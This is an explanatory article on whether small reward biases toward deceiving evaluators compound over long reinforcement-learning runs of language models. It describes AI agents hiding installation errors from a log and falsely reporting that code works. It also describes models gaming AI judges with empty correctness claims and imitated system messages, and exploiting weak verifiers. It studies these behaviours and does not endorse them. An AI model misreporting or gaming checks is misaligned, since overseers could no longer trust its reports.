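# Whether small expected policy gradients toward deception accumulate over long reinforcement learning runs

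## The claim, the reply to it, and the terms both use

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring the results of its actions and changing the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers of large language models first train a model to predict text, a stage called pre-training. They then use reinforcement learning to get the model to follow instructions, write working code and carry out long tasks.

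The score is only as reliable as the person or system that assigns it. If a model can sometimes earn a slightly higher score by misleading the scorer than by being honest, each round of training should, on average, push it slightly toward misleading. People who study AI safety disagree about whether these small pushes add up. They may compound over millions of attempts until the behavior is common. They may also disappear in random variation, be outweighed by stronger rewards for other things, or never begin because the model almost never tries the behavior.

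### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The "policy" is the model under training, viewed as this probability distribution over responses. An episode, or rollout, is one sampled response, or one complete attempt at a longer task, that receives a numerical reward. The evaluator that assigns the reward can be a person, a reward model (a second network that predicts people's ratings), an AI judge working from written instructions, or an automatic test. A training step is one change, computed from a batch of episodes, to the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior.

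A raw reward of 0.6 is hard to interpret, since it might be a poor result on an easy task or an excellent one on a hard task. Trainers therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better an episode's reward is than the average for comparable episodes. In the basic policy-gradient method, each episode contributes an update in the direction

g = A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to that response, and A(x, y) is the advantage. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the response fastest. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage means a larger move. The expected gradient is the average of g over all the episodes the policy could sample. It points in the direction that raises expected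 reward fastest, and a single batch gives only a noisy estimate of it.

Many current runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided, in the original version, by the group's standard deviation. GRPO therefore doesn't need a separate network to estimate expected reward.

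Trainers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model (usually the model before reinforcement learning). The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, multiplied by a weight β.

The reward enters the update as a single number, and the formula does not include the evaluator's reasons for giving it. Both sides of the dispute below rely on this fact.

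### Why an evaluator pays for being misled

Most evaluators see only part of what an AI does, so they can end up rewarding a cover-up, which an evaluator who saw everything would have no reason to do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a deliberately simple example in which an AI agent has to install two pieces of software by typing commands into a terminal. One is a graphics driver, and the other is CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for computing on graphics chips. The human evaluator sees only a log of the output. The driver installs successfully, but the CUDA installation fails.

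If the agent runs the plain command, the error appears in the log, and the human counts +1 for the driver and −5 for the error, for a total of −4. If the agent adds a short instruction that discards error messages, the log shows only the installed driver, and the total is +1. CUDA is missing from the computer in both cases, but the human prefers the second attempt, so training on that preference favors hiding the error.

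A careful human might notice that CUDA is missing from the log, and Lang and colleagues allow for this. On seeing such a log, their simulated human assigns probability p to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − p to it never having tried. Suppose the human rates an open failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 (one point lower for the concealment), and no attempt at 0. The human then rates the log without CUDA at −6p, so hiding a failure scores higher than admitting it whenever p is below 5/6, or about 0.83.

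These values fit the experiments Lang and colleagues report. The trained agent hid errors when p was 0.5 and left them visible when p was 0.9, though the two runs also differed in how often the installation succeeded. The threshold is uncomfortably high, since in this example the human has to think concealment five times as likely as the innocent explanation before concealment stops benefiting the agent.

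The paper turns the example into a definition. G is the true return of an episode (its total reward, judged with full knowledge), and G_obs is the return as it appears to the evaluator. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when that is positive, and zero otherwise. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and average G_obs are both higher. The definition doesn't require intent. When answers are either right (1) or wrong (0) and the evaluator always gives one of those two scores, the average overestimation error is the share of all responses that are wrong and accepted. Dividing that by the share of responses that are wrong gives the false-positive rate, the proportion of wrong responses that the evaluator accepts.

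Lang and colleagues also prove a theorem about where such training leads. They assume that what happened fully determines what the human sees, and they compare a policy that only appears best with one that is best but doesn't appear so. The first policy must show deceptive inflation, "overjustification" (accepting a real loss to make good work visible), or both.

This result applies to policies that have already maximized apparent reward. It leaves open whether a finite run of noisy updates with a small gap in reward would ever produce such a policy. The experiments don't settle this either, because the researchers found the best policy with value iteration, a method that solves small problems directly, so no weak gradient had to build up over time. The paper does establish that even a careful evaluator can reward concealment when it has only a partial view.

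In the installation example, the evaluator stands in for a person who ends up with a false belief, but much of the experimental work on language models uses automated evaluators. Misleading behavior is output that leads the evaluator to a false belief that raises the reward, whether or not the model intends it. The evaluator may be a person or an AI judge, and a trick that works on one may fail on the other. Reward hacking is broader and covers any way of earning reward without doing the intended task. A program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers is reward hacking, but if an automatic test is the only evaluator, the exploit need not give anyone a false belief. An experiment on that kind of exploit is evidence about how rewarded shortcuts spread, but extending the result to deception takes a further argument.

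### The claim, premise by premise

The gap in expected reward between misleading the evaluator and behaving honestly on the same task is the reward bias, written Δ. The claim that small biases accumulate rests on four premises:

1. Training updates follow the expected gradient. Individual batches scatter, but over many steps the average movement is toward higher expected reward.
2. The reward bias is consistent. Misleading the evaluator pays more than honesty across the relevant tasks, and it keeps paying as the run goes on.
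3. The run is long, so that even a small average push acts many times.
4. Nothing opposes the push. No penalty, competing reward or audit cancels it.

The conclusion is that the misleading behavior becomes more frequent.

The conclusion is hard to avoid if all four premises hold and the policy produces the behavior at least occasionally. The list takes that last condition for granted, but it is necessary because training can only reward what the policy samples. The first premise is close to a mathematical fact for the basic method above. It holds less exactly for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups whose rewards differ little. The other premises depend on the particular run and can be true of one company's training setup but false of another's, so the claim can't be settled for reinforcement learning in general.

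For example, suppose a model is being trained as a coding assistant, with rewards between 0 and 1. On 0.1% of hard tasks, it falsely reports that its code works. These false reports earn an average of 0.02 more than honest accounts of the failure would have. A gap of that size could easily arise, for instance, if honest accounts earn an average of 0.30 in partial credit, while the evaluator gives full reward to 32% of false reports and nothing to the rest.

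In a million attempts at hard tasks, this model makes about 1,000 false reports, which together earn about 20 points more than honesty would have. If the average hard task earns 0.30, the million attempts earn about 300,000 points. The advantage subtracts the average reward before any update, so the relevant comparison is between a false report and the other responses to the same task, not between 20 points and 300,000. On average, the false report scores slightly higher than those responses.

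### Cotra's argument that imperfect feedback rewards deception

The second premise needs a reason to expect evaluators' mistakes to favor deception consistently. Random mistakes would have little net effect, since errors in favor of honesty would cancel errors against it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known argument for expecting this consistent bias in 2022. She imagined a company that uses human feedback on a wide range of tasks to train a single powerful model, which she called Alex. The company makes only the obvious safety efforts, such as marking down any dishonesty it notices.

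Cotra argues that human evaluators make systematic mistakes because they have biases and limited time and knowledge. On some tasks, the highest-rated response is therefore one that looks good to the evaluator, or tells the evaluator something welcome, at the expense of the truth. A policy that is always honest loses reward on those tasks. A policy that does whatever earns the highest rating, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", is honest where honesty earns more reward and deceptive where deception does, so it scores at least as well on every task and better on some. Training that selects for reward should then favor this policy, she argues. Penalizing the lies that evaluators catch helps less than one might hope, because it also rewards the policy for distinguishing lies that will be caught from those that won't.

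A reader of Cotra's essay objected that training cannot jump straight to a skilled manipulator. Because training changes the parameters a little at a time, it would first have to produce a model that manipulates badly. If the company catches and punishes clumsy manipulation, that model gets less reward than an honest one, and training moves away from manipulation before the model becomes skilled at it.

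Another reader answered that a model could learn the abilities deception requires from harmless work. Explaining science well requires understanding what people believe, and long tasks require planning. A model that had those abilities and aimed to get reward could hold off from deceiving anyone while the risk of being caught was high and start once it was low. It would then never go through a phase of clumsy deception that training could punish. This answer assumes that the model is already trying to get reward, and much of the dispute is about whether training produces such models. The answer also has less force in the coding example, where false reports already earn more reward on average than honest ones at the model's present level of skill.

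### Turner's reply

The most direct challenge to the claim comes from a 2022 discussion beneath "The shard theory of human values", a post by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes their theory, which is about people: human values are influences on decision-making that reinforcement builds up and particular contexts activate. Pope and Turner call these influences shards. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. The mechanism carries over to artificial networks. According to LessWrong's *shard theory* page, when a shard is rewarded, the circuits behind it become more likely to trigger again on similar inputs.

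A commenter objected that a theory of this kind seems to predict deception. If a behavior tricks people into approving, the commenter wrote, whatever shard led to it gets reinforced. One example was a robot gripper that places its hand between the camera and an object so that it appears to have picked the object up. Another was a model that designs engineering projects and, after being punished for a plan with obvious pollution, might learn to make the pollution less obvious. Earlier in the same thread, the commenter had argued that people's values stay cooperative largely because they live among others who respond to how they behave.

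Turner's reply is based on credit assignment, meaning which of the model's internal computations an update strengthens after a reward. Suppose an AI says something that makes people wrongly believe it saved a life, and they reward it. Training does not necessarily strengthen computations for deceiving people. The AI may have made the statement because it predicted that the listener would approve, in which case the reward strengthens approval-seeking, which Turner considered bad in a different way. Or the AI may have produced the statement as a likely continuation of the text, as models learn to do in pre-training, and the reward then strengthens that habit.

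The commenter conceded that the update need not create a general tendency to deceive, but kept the prediction. The update still strengthens some tendency to repeat what the AI did before, so presumably there will be more occasions when people wrongly believe the AI saved a life. This holds whether the tendency is deception, approval-seeking or a preference for impressive-sounding charity.

Turner answered that people would catch an AI that just kept repeating a false claim and would stop rewarding it. If the AI had planned to be rewarded wrongly, it was already deceptive, so the reward did not make it deceptive.

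Turner is right about credit assignment, as the update formula shows. The gradient of log π(y | x) changes parameters according to how they contributed to that response. If no computation about the evaluator's beliefs contributed, the update can't directly strengthen one. But the formula also supports the commenter's point, because a positive advantage makes the response more likely on that prompt, and usually on similar prompts, whatever computation produced it.

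Turner's last answer, that people would find out, differs from the earlier ones because it is a prediction about evaluators. It denies the second premise of the claim. The prediction is plausible for a crude falsehood repeated to the same people. It is much less plausible for the coding assistant, whose evaluator already catches most false reports and still gives them slightly more reward on average. A fixed reward model does not update in response to a pattern of false reports, so the extra reward continues until someone inspects the episodes and changes the reward.

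The two came closer to agreeing on a human example. The commenter described software developers who raise a possible security problem, alarm the users and learn from the reaction to keep quiet next time. Turner accepted that the feedback there has at least one factor that pushes toward deception. But he rejected the inference from this to the general conclusion that feedback produces deceptive people, which amounts to doubting the fourth premise. He argued that other influences also act on people and that we can observe how they turn out.

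### Frequency and disposition

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The question of frequency is whether the misleading behavior becomes more common as training goes on. The question of disposition is what inside the model produces the behavior, and what else that same thing will produce. The four premises, if true, settle only the question of frequency. Turner's point about credit assignment bears on disposition. Cotra draws conclusions about both, but only because Alex, as she describes it, already understands its evaluators and plans around them.

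Suppose the coding assistant's false reports rise from 0.1% of hard tasks to 20%. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on its reports, whatever the cause, but the cause affects how far the problem spreads and how to fix it. If the model has picked up a habit of ending its work by saying that the tests passed, the habit will probably show up in other coding tasks, and a trainer can remove the reward for it by checking that statement against the real test results. If the model has learned to estimate what the evaluator will fail to check, the same change may only move the false statements to another part of the report, and they may also appear in work unrelated to code. The count of false reports during training could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about how the model behaves when the evaluator or the task changes.

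## How to calculate the push from a small reward bias

How fast a misleading behavior spreads depends on how common it already is, how much extra reward it earns, and how the training method turns reward into changes in probability. In a simplified model, we can use a few lines of algebra to estimate from these three factors how many training steps the spread takes. For the coding assistant, two standard update rules give estimates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even though both favor higher reward.

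### Two growth laws

Suppose the coding assistant has failed a hard task and has only two possible responses. It falsely reports success with probability p and honestly describes the failure with probability 1 − p. The log-odds of a false report,

z = ln(p / (1 − p)),

describes this policy with a single number. It is 0 when the two responses are equally likely and about −6.9 when p is 0.1%.

Treat z as the model's only parameter. False reports earn Δ more than honest ones, so the expected reward is the honest reward plus pΔ. Plain gradient ascent moves z in proportion to how much the expected reward changes when z changes. A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

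dz/dt = η p(1 − p)Δ.

Here t counts training steps, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves.

The natural gradient measures the size of a step differently. It counts how much the step changes the probabilities of the responses, and ignores how far the parameters move. When p is close to zero, even a large change in z hardly affects what the model does, so the natural gradient allows a larger change. In this example it divides the plain gradient by p(1 − p), which leaves

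dz/dt = ηΔ.

This is a case of replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which a strategy spreads at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

Solving the two equations gives the number of steps that false reports need to rise from a starting frequency p₀ to 50%:

- Plain gradient: [(1 − p₀)/p₀ − p₀/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (ηΔ), which is roughly 1/(ηΔp₀) when p₀ is small.
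- Replicator: ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) / (ηΔ), which is roughly ln(1/p₀)/(ηΔ).

For the coding assistant, p₀ is 0.001 and Δ is 0.02. With η set to 1, the plain gradient takes 1,013/0.02, or about 50,600 steps, and the replicator law takes 6.91/0.02, or about 345 steps. The table divides each total into stages and rounds the figures.

| Rise in false reports | Plain gradient | Replicator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 45,200 steps | 116 steps |
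| 1% to 10% | 4,700 steps | 120 steps |
| 10% to 50% | 660 steps | 110 steps |

Under the plain gradient, almost 90% of the time passes before false reports reach 1%. After 10,000 steps, they have risen only from 0.1% to 0.125%. Under the replicator law, each tenfold increase takes about as long as the one before.

The starting frequency therefore matters far more under the plain gradient than under the replicator law. If false reports began at 0.01%, the plain gradient would take about 500,000 steps, ten times as many as before, while the replicator law would take about 460. Halving Δ doubles the time under both.

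The step counts mean little, because η = 1 is a convenient choice and learning rates aren't comparable between the two rules. Even giving each response its own parameter, instead of using one parameter for both, would double the speed of the plain gradient. The way the time depends on p₀ and Δ does carry over to other settings.

### Why rarity slows the plain gradient

If only one sampled response in a thousand is a false report, false reports get a weight of only a thousandth in the expected gradient, however well each one scores. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) trace the difference between the usual policy gradient and replicator dynamics to this factor. The usual policy gradient changes a response's log-odds according to its advantage multiplied by its current probability, while replicator dynamics uses the advantage alone.

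Hennes and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a repeated game in which a player wins by matching the opponent's coin. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the switch, a player trained with the plain gradient has almost stopped choosing tails, so rewards for tails have little effect on its updates and it recovers slowly. A player trained with Hedge, an algorithm that follows the replicator law in discrete steps, adapts quickly. When the researchers added a third option that always loses, the plain-gradient player's losses relative to the best fixed choice now grew in proportion to the length of the game, while Hedge's stayed constant.

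A useless third option can slow the growth of a rare but better response, and can even make it rarer relative to the most common one. Mei and Osband (2026) explain why in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Bad responses lower the average reward, which gives the most common response a positive advantage. Because that response is so common, its log-odds rise at nearly full speed, while those of the rare, better response barely move. In one of their examples, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that started with a 1% chance of choosing the best option needed over 7,000 iterations to escape an inferior one, even though every update used the exact gradient.

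Suppose the coding assistant sometimes submits an empty report, which earns 0, while honest reports earn 0.30 and false reports earn 0.32. By their condition, when almost all reports are honest, false reports gain on honest ones only if they outnumber empty reports by at least 0.30/(2 × 0.02), or 7.5 to 1. A model that produces false and empty reports equally often would therefore move toward honesty at first, even though false reports earn the most. Under the replicator law, false reports would gain on honest ones from the start.

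Mei and Osband also analyze a modified gradient, from Osband's earlier work, that removes this trap by giving little weight to responses with negative advantages, especially rare ones. For its limiting form, they prove a bound on the escape time that is logarithmic in the ratio between the two responses' starting probabilities, but the bound also contains a factor of one over the combined probability of all responses except the dominant one. With only two responses, that combined probability is p₀, so the long wait for false reports in the table would remain even with the modification.

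The plain gradient doesn't protect against a rare behavior forever. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each choice, the policy converges to the choice with the highest reward. The constants in their convergence rate depend on where the policy starts. So in this idealized setting, a consistent bias eventually determines which choice the policy converges to, and the practical question is whether the policy gets there before training stops.

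### Which law real training resembles

Several theoretical results seem to support the fast law. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, in the standard setting with one parameter per choice, the natural gradient is identical to a classical algorithm that multiplies each choice's probability by a factor depending on its advantage. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows something similar for an idealized version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), GRPO's predecessor: as the steps become very small, the log-probability of every action changes at a rate equal to its advantage.

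That analysis relies on a critic, a second model that estimates the value of every action, including those the policy did not sample. GRPO has no critic and learns only from the responses in the batch. To reproduce the replicator law from samples alone, a trainer would have to multiply the weight of each false report by 1,000 to make up for its rarity. GRPO does not reweight rare responses this way, so the factor of p should remain.

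There is also a reason not to add the bonus. According to *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), a method that learns from its own samples must react slowly when it happens to sample an inferior choice repeatedly. Otherwise, it can commit to that choice and never sample the alternatives again. A behavior that starts at 0.1% would be among the alternatives most likely to disappear.

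The optimizer complicates the comparison. Most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative, which divides each parameter's update by the typical recent size of its gradient. If some parameters mattered only for false reports, Adam would enlarge their small updates and partly offset the slower learning caused by the rarity of those reports. But most parameters in a language model affect many behaviors, so the common behaviors probably determine the gradient size that Adam divides by.

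The best direct evidence comes from *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), which used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with an AI judge as the only source of reward. The model learned to deceive the judge with empty phrases, such as a bare claim that the answer was correct. The researchers compared the training step at which each trick became common with the trick's exposure. They calculated exposure by multiplying how often the starting policy produced the trick by how often the judge accepted it. On logarithmic scales the slope was −1.03, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps.

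The plain-gradient law predicts a slope close to −1, because under that law the takeover time depends on the product of starting frequency and reward. The replicator law predicts a much weaker dependence on starting frequency. The fit uses 12 takeovers in one small model, and the researchers had planted the tricks in the model's fine-tuning data to make them common enough to study. Still, it suggests the coding assistant's case is closer to the slow column of the table than to the fast one.

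### The comparison that sets the sign

The calculation so far has mainly compared false reports with honest reports of failure. In practice, the model also solves some hard tasks, and the advantage compares each response's reward with the average for all responses to the same prompt, including the successful ones. A false report can therefore earn more than an honest report of failure without having a positive advantage.

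Suppose the assistant solves a task in a fraction s of its attempts, earning 1 for each success and 0.30 for each honest failure. Its average reward is 0.30 + 0.70s, ignoring the rare false reports. A false report earns 0.32 on average, which is higher only if s is below 0.02/0.70, or about 2.9%. If the assistant solves the task one time in ten, its average reward is 0.37, so training discourages false reports even though they earn 0.02 more than honest failures.

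If rewards are simply accept or reject, misleading responses become more likely only if the evaluator accepts them more often than the average response to the same prompt. Lyu and colleagues use this condition to explain which tricks can become more common. In one of their runs, the judge accepted text imitating a system message 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the starting policy's responses overall. That trick did not take hold within 300 steps, although the researchers had predicted it would be the first to do so. A positive advantage can evidently be too small to matter in a run of that length.

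If the condition isn't met, the model would make fewer false reports over time but misreport a growing share of its failures. Under the replicator law, false reports and honest failures would both become less common as successes increased, but false reports would decline at a slower rate because they earn 0.02 more reward.

The plain gradient can produce the same pattern more strongly, for a different reason. Take a model with one parameter for each type of response that starts with a 20% success rate and a 0.1% rate of false reports. The average reward is about 0.44, so both honestly and falsely reported failures have negative advantages. Honestly reported failures are far more common, so the update reduces their probability much more, and some of that probability goes to false reports. As the success rate rises to 50%, the rate of false reports rises to about 0.125%. By the time the success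 rate reaches 80%, the rate of false reports has returned to 0.1%, but the model now misreports about 0.5% of its failures, four times the original share.

This drift is temporary, and the overall rate of false reports falls as the model approaches complete success. The comparison with the average response is the better guide to whether that rate will keep growing.

### What GRPO does to a small gap

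GRPO makes the comparison within a small group and then rescales it. With groups of eight and rewards of 0 or 1, suppose that the evaluator accepts k of the eight responses. Each accepted response gets the advantage

A = √(7(8 − k) / (8k)).

If the evaluator accepts only one of the eight responses, that response gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. These figures use the sample standard deviation. Dividing by eight instead of seven in the variance makes them slightly larger. If all eight responses receive the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

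A trick that the judge accepts therefore moves the policy almost five times as far when it is the only success in its group as when it is one of six. This may help explain why the judge exploits studied by Lyu and colleagues took hold only on hard prompts.

The size of the push also depends on what happens when the trick fails. If the evaluator accepts a fraction f of false reports and a fraction m of all responses, Lyu and colleagues approximate the average advantage of a false report as

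(f − m) / √(m(1 − m)).

With f at 0.32 and m at 0.30, the average advantage is about 0.04, roughly double the raw gap of 0.02. The same gap produces a larger advantage when acceptance is rarer, such as about 0.09 with f at 0.07 and m at 0.05.

These figures assume that every response earns either 0 or 1. In the coding example, honest accounts of failure earn partial credit, and GRPO's rescaling can then reverse the direction of the push. Suppose seven honest accounts each earn exactly 0.30 and the eighth response is a false report. The false report earns 0.70 more than the others if the evaluator accepts it and 0.30 less if the evaluator rejects it. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in size, because a single outlier in a group of eight gets an advantage of about +2.5 or −2.5 no matter how far it is from the rest. The evaluator rejects 68% of false reports, so their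 average advantage is 0.32 × 2.5 − 0.68 × 2.5, or about −0.9.

The same reward bias of 0.02 can thus produce a weak push toward false reports or a strong push away from them, depending on how much the rewards for honest accounts vary. Real partial credit would rarely be perfectly uniform, so most runs should fall between these cases. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation preserves the sign of the raw gap. Anyone estimating the push in a particular run therefore needs the distribution of rewards within groups, not just the average value of Δ.

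### Growth without any extra reward

The calculations above mostly treat each response as if it had its own parameter. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so an update that makes one more likely can make another more likely too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that this sharing can spread an exploit that earns no more than a correct answer.

Moya and colleagues study an automatic test that gives a reward of 1 or 0. It accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Such reward hacking need not deceive anyone. Let a be the share of all responses that the test accepts, and let h be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. They analyze gradient flow, an idealized form of training that follows the exact expected gradient in infinitely small steps.

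For each group of responses, there is a direction in parameter space that raises the group's log-probability fastest. Call these directions s_H for hacks, s_G for correct responses and s_N for rejected ones. The log-odds that an accepted response is a hack then change at the rate

a(1 − a) × [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The factor a(1 − a) is positive as long as the test accepts some responses and rejects others, so it affects only the speed. The two terms in the brackets determine the direction.

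Moya and colleagues call h‖s_H − s_G‖² "hack bias". It is the hacked share (h) multiplied by the squared distance between the directions for hacks (s_H) and correct responses (s_G), and it is never negative. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so each update favors them more as they become more common.

The other term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", measures a side effect of training the model toward correct responses and away from rejected ones. The leakage is positive if this training helps hacks more than it helps correct responses. If it helps correct responses more, the leakage is negative and works against hack bias. The hacked share grows exactly when the sum of the two terms is positive.

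Neither term contains a reward gap, because hacks and correct responses both earn 1. If every response had its own parameter, the replicator law would leave the ratio of hacks to correct responses unchanged, but gradient flow could move it in either direction. In the simplest case, a single prompt has one parameter each for its correct, hacked and rejected responses. Under gradient flow, hacks then become a larger share of the responses the test accepts only if they already outnumber correct ones, so rare hacks would become a smaller share.

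Shared parameters can move this threshold. In a small simulated problem with exact gradients, Moya and colleagues set the leakage to −1 and the squared distance to 4 at the start of training, so the hacked share initially grows only if it exceeds 25%. When hacks began at 10% of accepted responses, acceptance and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved for a while and then declined. At 50%, correctness fell throughout, even though acceptance kept rising. Correctness can improve at first while the hacked share grows, because total acceptance is also rising. It falls once the shift toward hacks outweighs the gain from passing the test more often.

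The researchers then changed only the features of the rejected responses, keeping the initial hacked share at 30%. With leakage of +1, correctness began to fall early in training, and with leakage of −3 it never fell. Two runs that start with the same acceptance rate and share of hacks can therefore end differently if their rejected responses have different features.

For a behavior as rare as the coding assistant's false reports, hack bias is close to zero, so leakage determines what happens at first. Suppose rejected reports tend to sound hesitant, correct ones confident, and false ones even more confident. An update that teaches the model to sound confident would then promote false reports most, even if the batch contained none. In that case, the two-response calculation could badly overestimate how long false reports take to spread. If leakage is negative instead, they may never spread.

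Moya and colleagues also tested their account on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each one with two digits, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The automatic test checked only the last two. Each prompt also included a hint that began incorrectly but ended in the correct two digits, so the model could pass the test by copying the hint instead of solving the task. An honest attempt with a mistake near the beginning would also pass, so "hack" here means any wrong answer that passes the test.

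The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 20 rounds, a total of 320 responses. Averaged over five runs, acceptance on new problems rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. A second fine-tuning mixture gave a similar result, but a correction based on auditing accepted answers reversed the trend. Someone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well, and Moya and colleagues prove that one cannot, in general, detect the problem from a record of the test's verdicts.

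The experiment shows how quickly an exploit can take over when it earns no more than the correct answer, but the exploit was already common at the start. Hacks made up 56% of accepted responses before GRPO began, which is above the one-half threshold in the simplest case and gave hack bias many examples to act on. If hacks had started at 0.1% of responses, a run of 320 responses would have had only about a 27% chance of containing any.

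## How to tell whether gradient noise hides the push

The growth laws above use the expected gradient, but a real run can only estimate it from samples. Each of the coding assistant's false reports earns either full reward or nothing, and a gap of 0.02 is small compared with that variation. A short run could easily move the model away from false reports by chance. Over a longer run, chance effects tend to cancel while the push keeps adding up.

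### The crossover between push and noise

In the two-response model, z is the log-odds of a false report and p is its probability. Each episode changes z by

α(r − r̄)s.

Here r is the episode's reward, r̄ is the average reward, and α is the step size per episode (the learning rate divided by the batch size). The factor s is 1 − p after a false report and −p after an honest one. The average change is αp(1 − p)Δ, the same push as before. The random part of the change has a variance of about α²vp(1 − p), where v is the variance of the reward for a given type of response.

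Over T episodes, the pushes add up to αTp(1 − p)Δ. If the random changes are independent, their variances add, so their standard deviation grows only with the square root of T, to α√(Tvp(1 − p)). After 100 episodes, the push is 100 times as large as after one, but the noise is only 10 times as large. The two are equal when

T* = v / (p(1 − p)Δ²).

With v at 0.25, the highest possible variance for a reward of 0 or 1, the coding assistant needs about 625,000 episodes. If false reports start at 1% instead of 0.1%, it needs about 63,000. If they start at 0.1% but the gap is only 0.002, it needs about 62.5 million, because T* is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

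The 625,000 episodes contain about 625 false reports, which is roughly the number needed to estimate the average reward for false reports with a standard error of 0.02. Honest reports are so common that they add little uncertainty.

The chance that the run has moved toward false reports rises gradually with the number of episodes. If the noise is roughly normal, that chance is about 62% after 0.1T* episodes, 84% after T* and 98% after 4T*.

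### What the learning rate changes

The step size α multiplies both the push and the noise, so it cancels from T*. It still determines how far the policy has moved at the crossover, when the push has changed the log-odds by αv/Δ, or 12.5α in the example.

For example, with a learning rate of 1 and batches of 256 episodes, that change is about 0.05. After about 2,400 training steps, false reports have risen from 0.1% to only 0.105%. The plain gradient needs 50,600 steps to bring them to 50%, which is roughly 13 million episodes, or 20 times T*. In this run, the push is slow, but noise does little to hide it.

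When α is 1, noise matters much more. Each false report moves the log-odds by about 0.5 at random, so over about 20 false reports, chance alone can make them ten times rarer or ten times more common. A small learning rate averages out this noise before the policy has moved far, but with a large one, noise can determine whether false reports become more or less common.

The formula also treats p as fixed, but p changes during training, and noise matters most while the behavior is rare. T* falls to about 7,000 episodes if false reports reach 10%, and rises to more than 6 million if chance reduces them to 0.01%. A behavior that the model stops producing gets no push.

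### Random and systematic evaluator errors

Evaluator errors affect both v and Δ, and whether they cancel depends on whether they are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A systematic error also depends on something else about the task or the response, such as a keyword, so the model may learn to trigger it.

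In the coding example, suppose that honest accounts of failure also earn either 0 or 1, and that the evaluator accepts 30% of them, compared with 32% of false reports. If chance determines which false reports it accepts, that randomness contributes to v. The difference of two percentage points between the acceptance rates contributes to Δ, and more data will not average it away.

The average gap can also be small when one kind of false report has a much larger gap. Suppose one false report in ten includes an invented test log, and the evaluator accepts 60% of those. It must then accept about 29% of the other false reports to keep the average at 32%. Reports with invented logs appear on only 0.01% of hard tasks, but their gap is 0.30, so their crossover comes after about 28,000 episodes, rather than the 625,000 calculated from the average gap. Training would push the model toward inventing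 logs and slightly away from the other false reports. Measuring only the average gap would therefore greatly overestimate how long the push takes to show.

### Random errors mostly cost time

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. They trained Qwen3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, while randomly reversing the test results for whole groups of responses. Without reversals, the model averaged 0.890 on validation problems late in training. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average stayed within 1 percentage point of that. It was 2 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The confidence intervals are wide, and the one at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

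Reversing a group's results flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage shrinks to 1 − 2q times its original value, while the noise stays about the same size. T* grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)², which is about 2.8 when q is 20%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%. This fits the sharp loss at 40% in a run of fixed length. The same errors would slow the growth of false reports, because they weaken every push in the reward.

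Errors in individual responses did more damage than errors in whole groups. Reversing all the results for a random 10% of responses lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Individual reversals scramble the within-group ranking that GRPO learns from. The comparison used only two runs with individual reversals.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for when random evaluator errors reverse the direction of learning. It depends on J, the share of correct responses that the evaluator accepts minus the share of wrong responses that it accepts. In their model of GRPO, wrong responses become rarer when J is positive, become more common when J is negative, and show no systematic change when J is zero. Random errors that leave J positive therefore change the speed of learning but not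 where it ends. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted.

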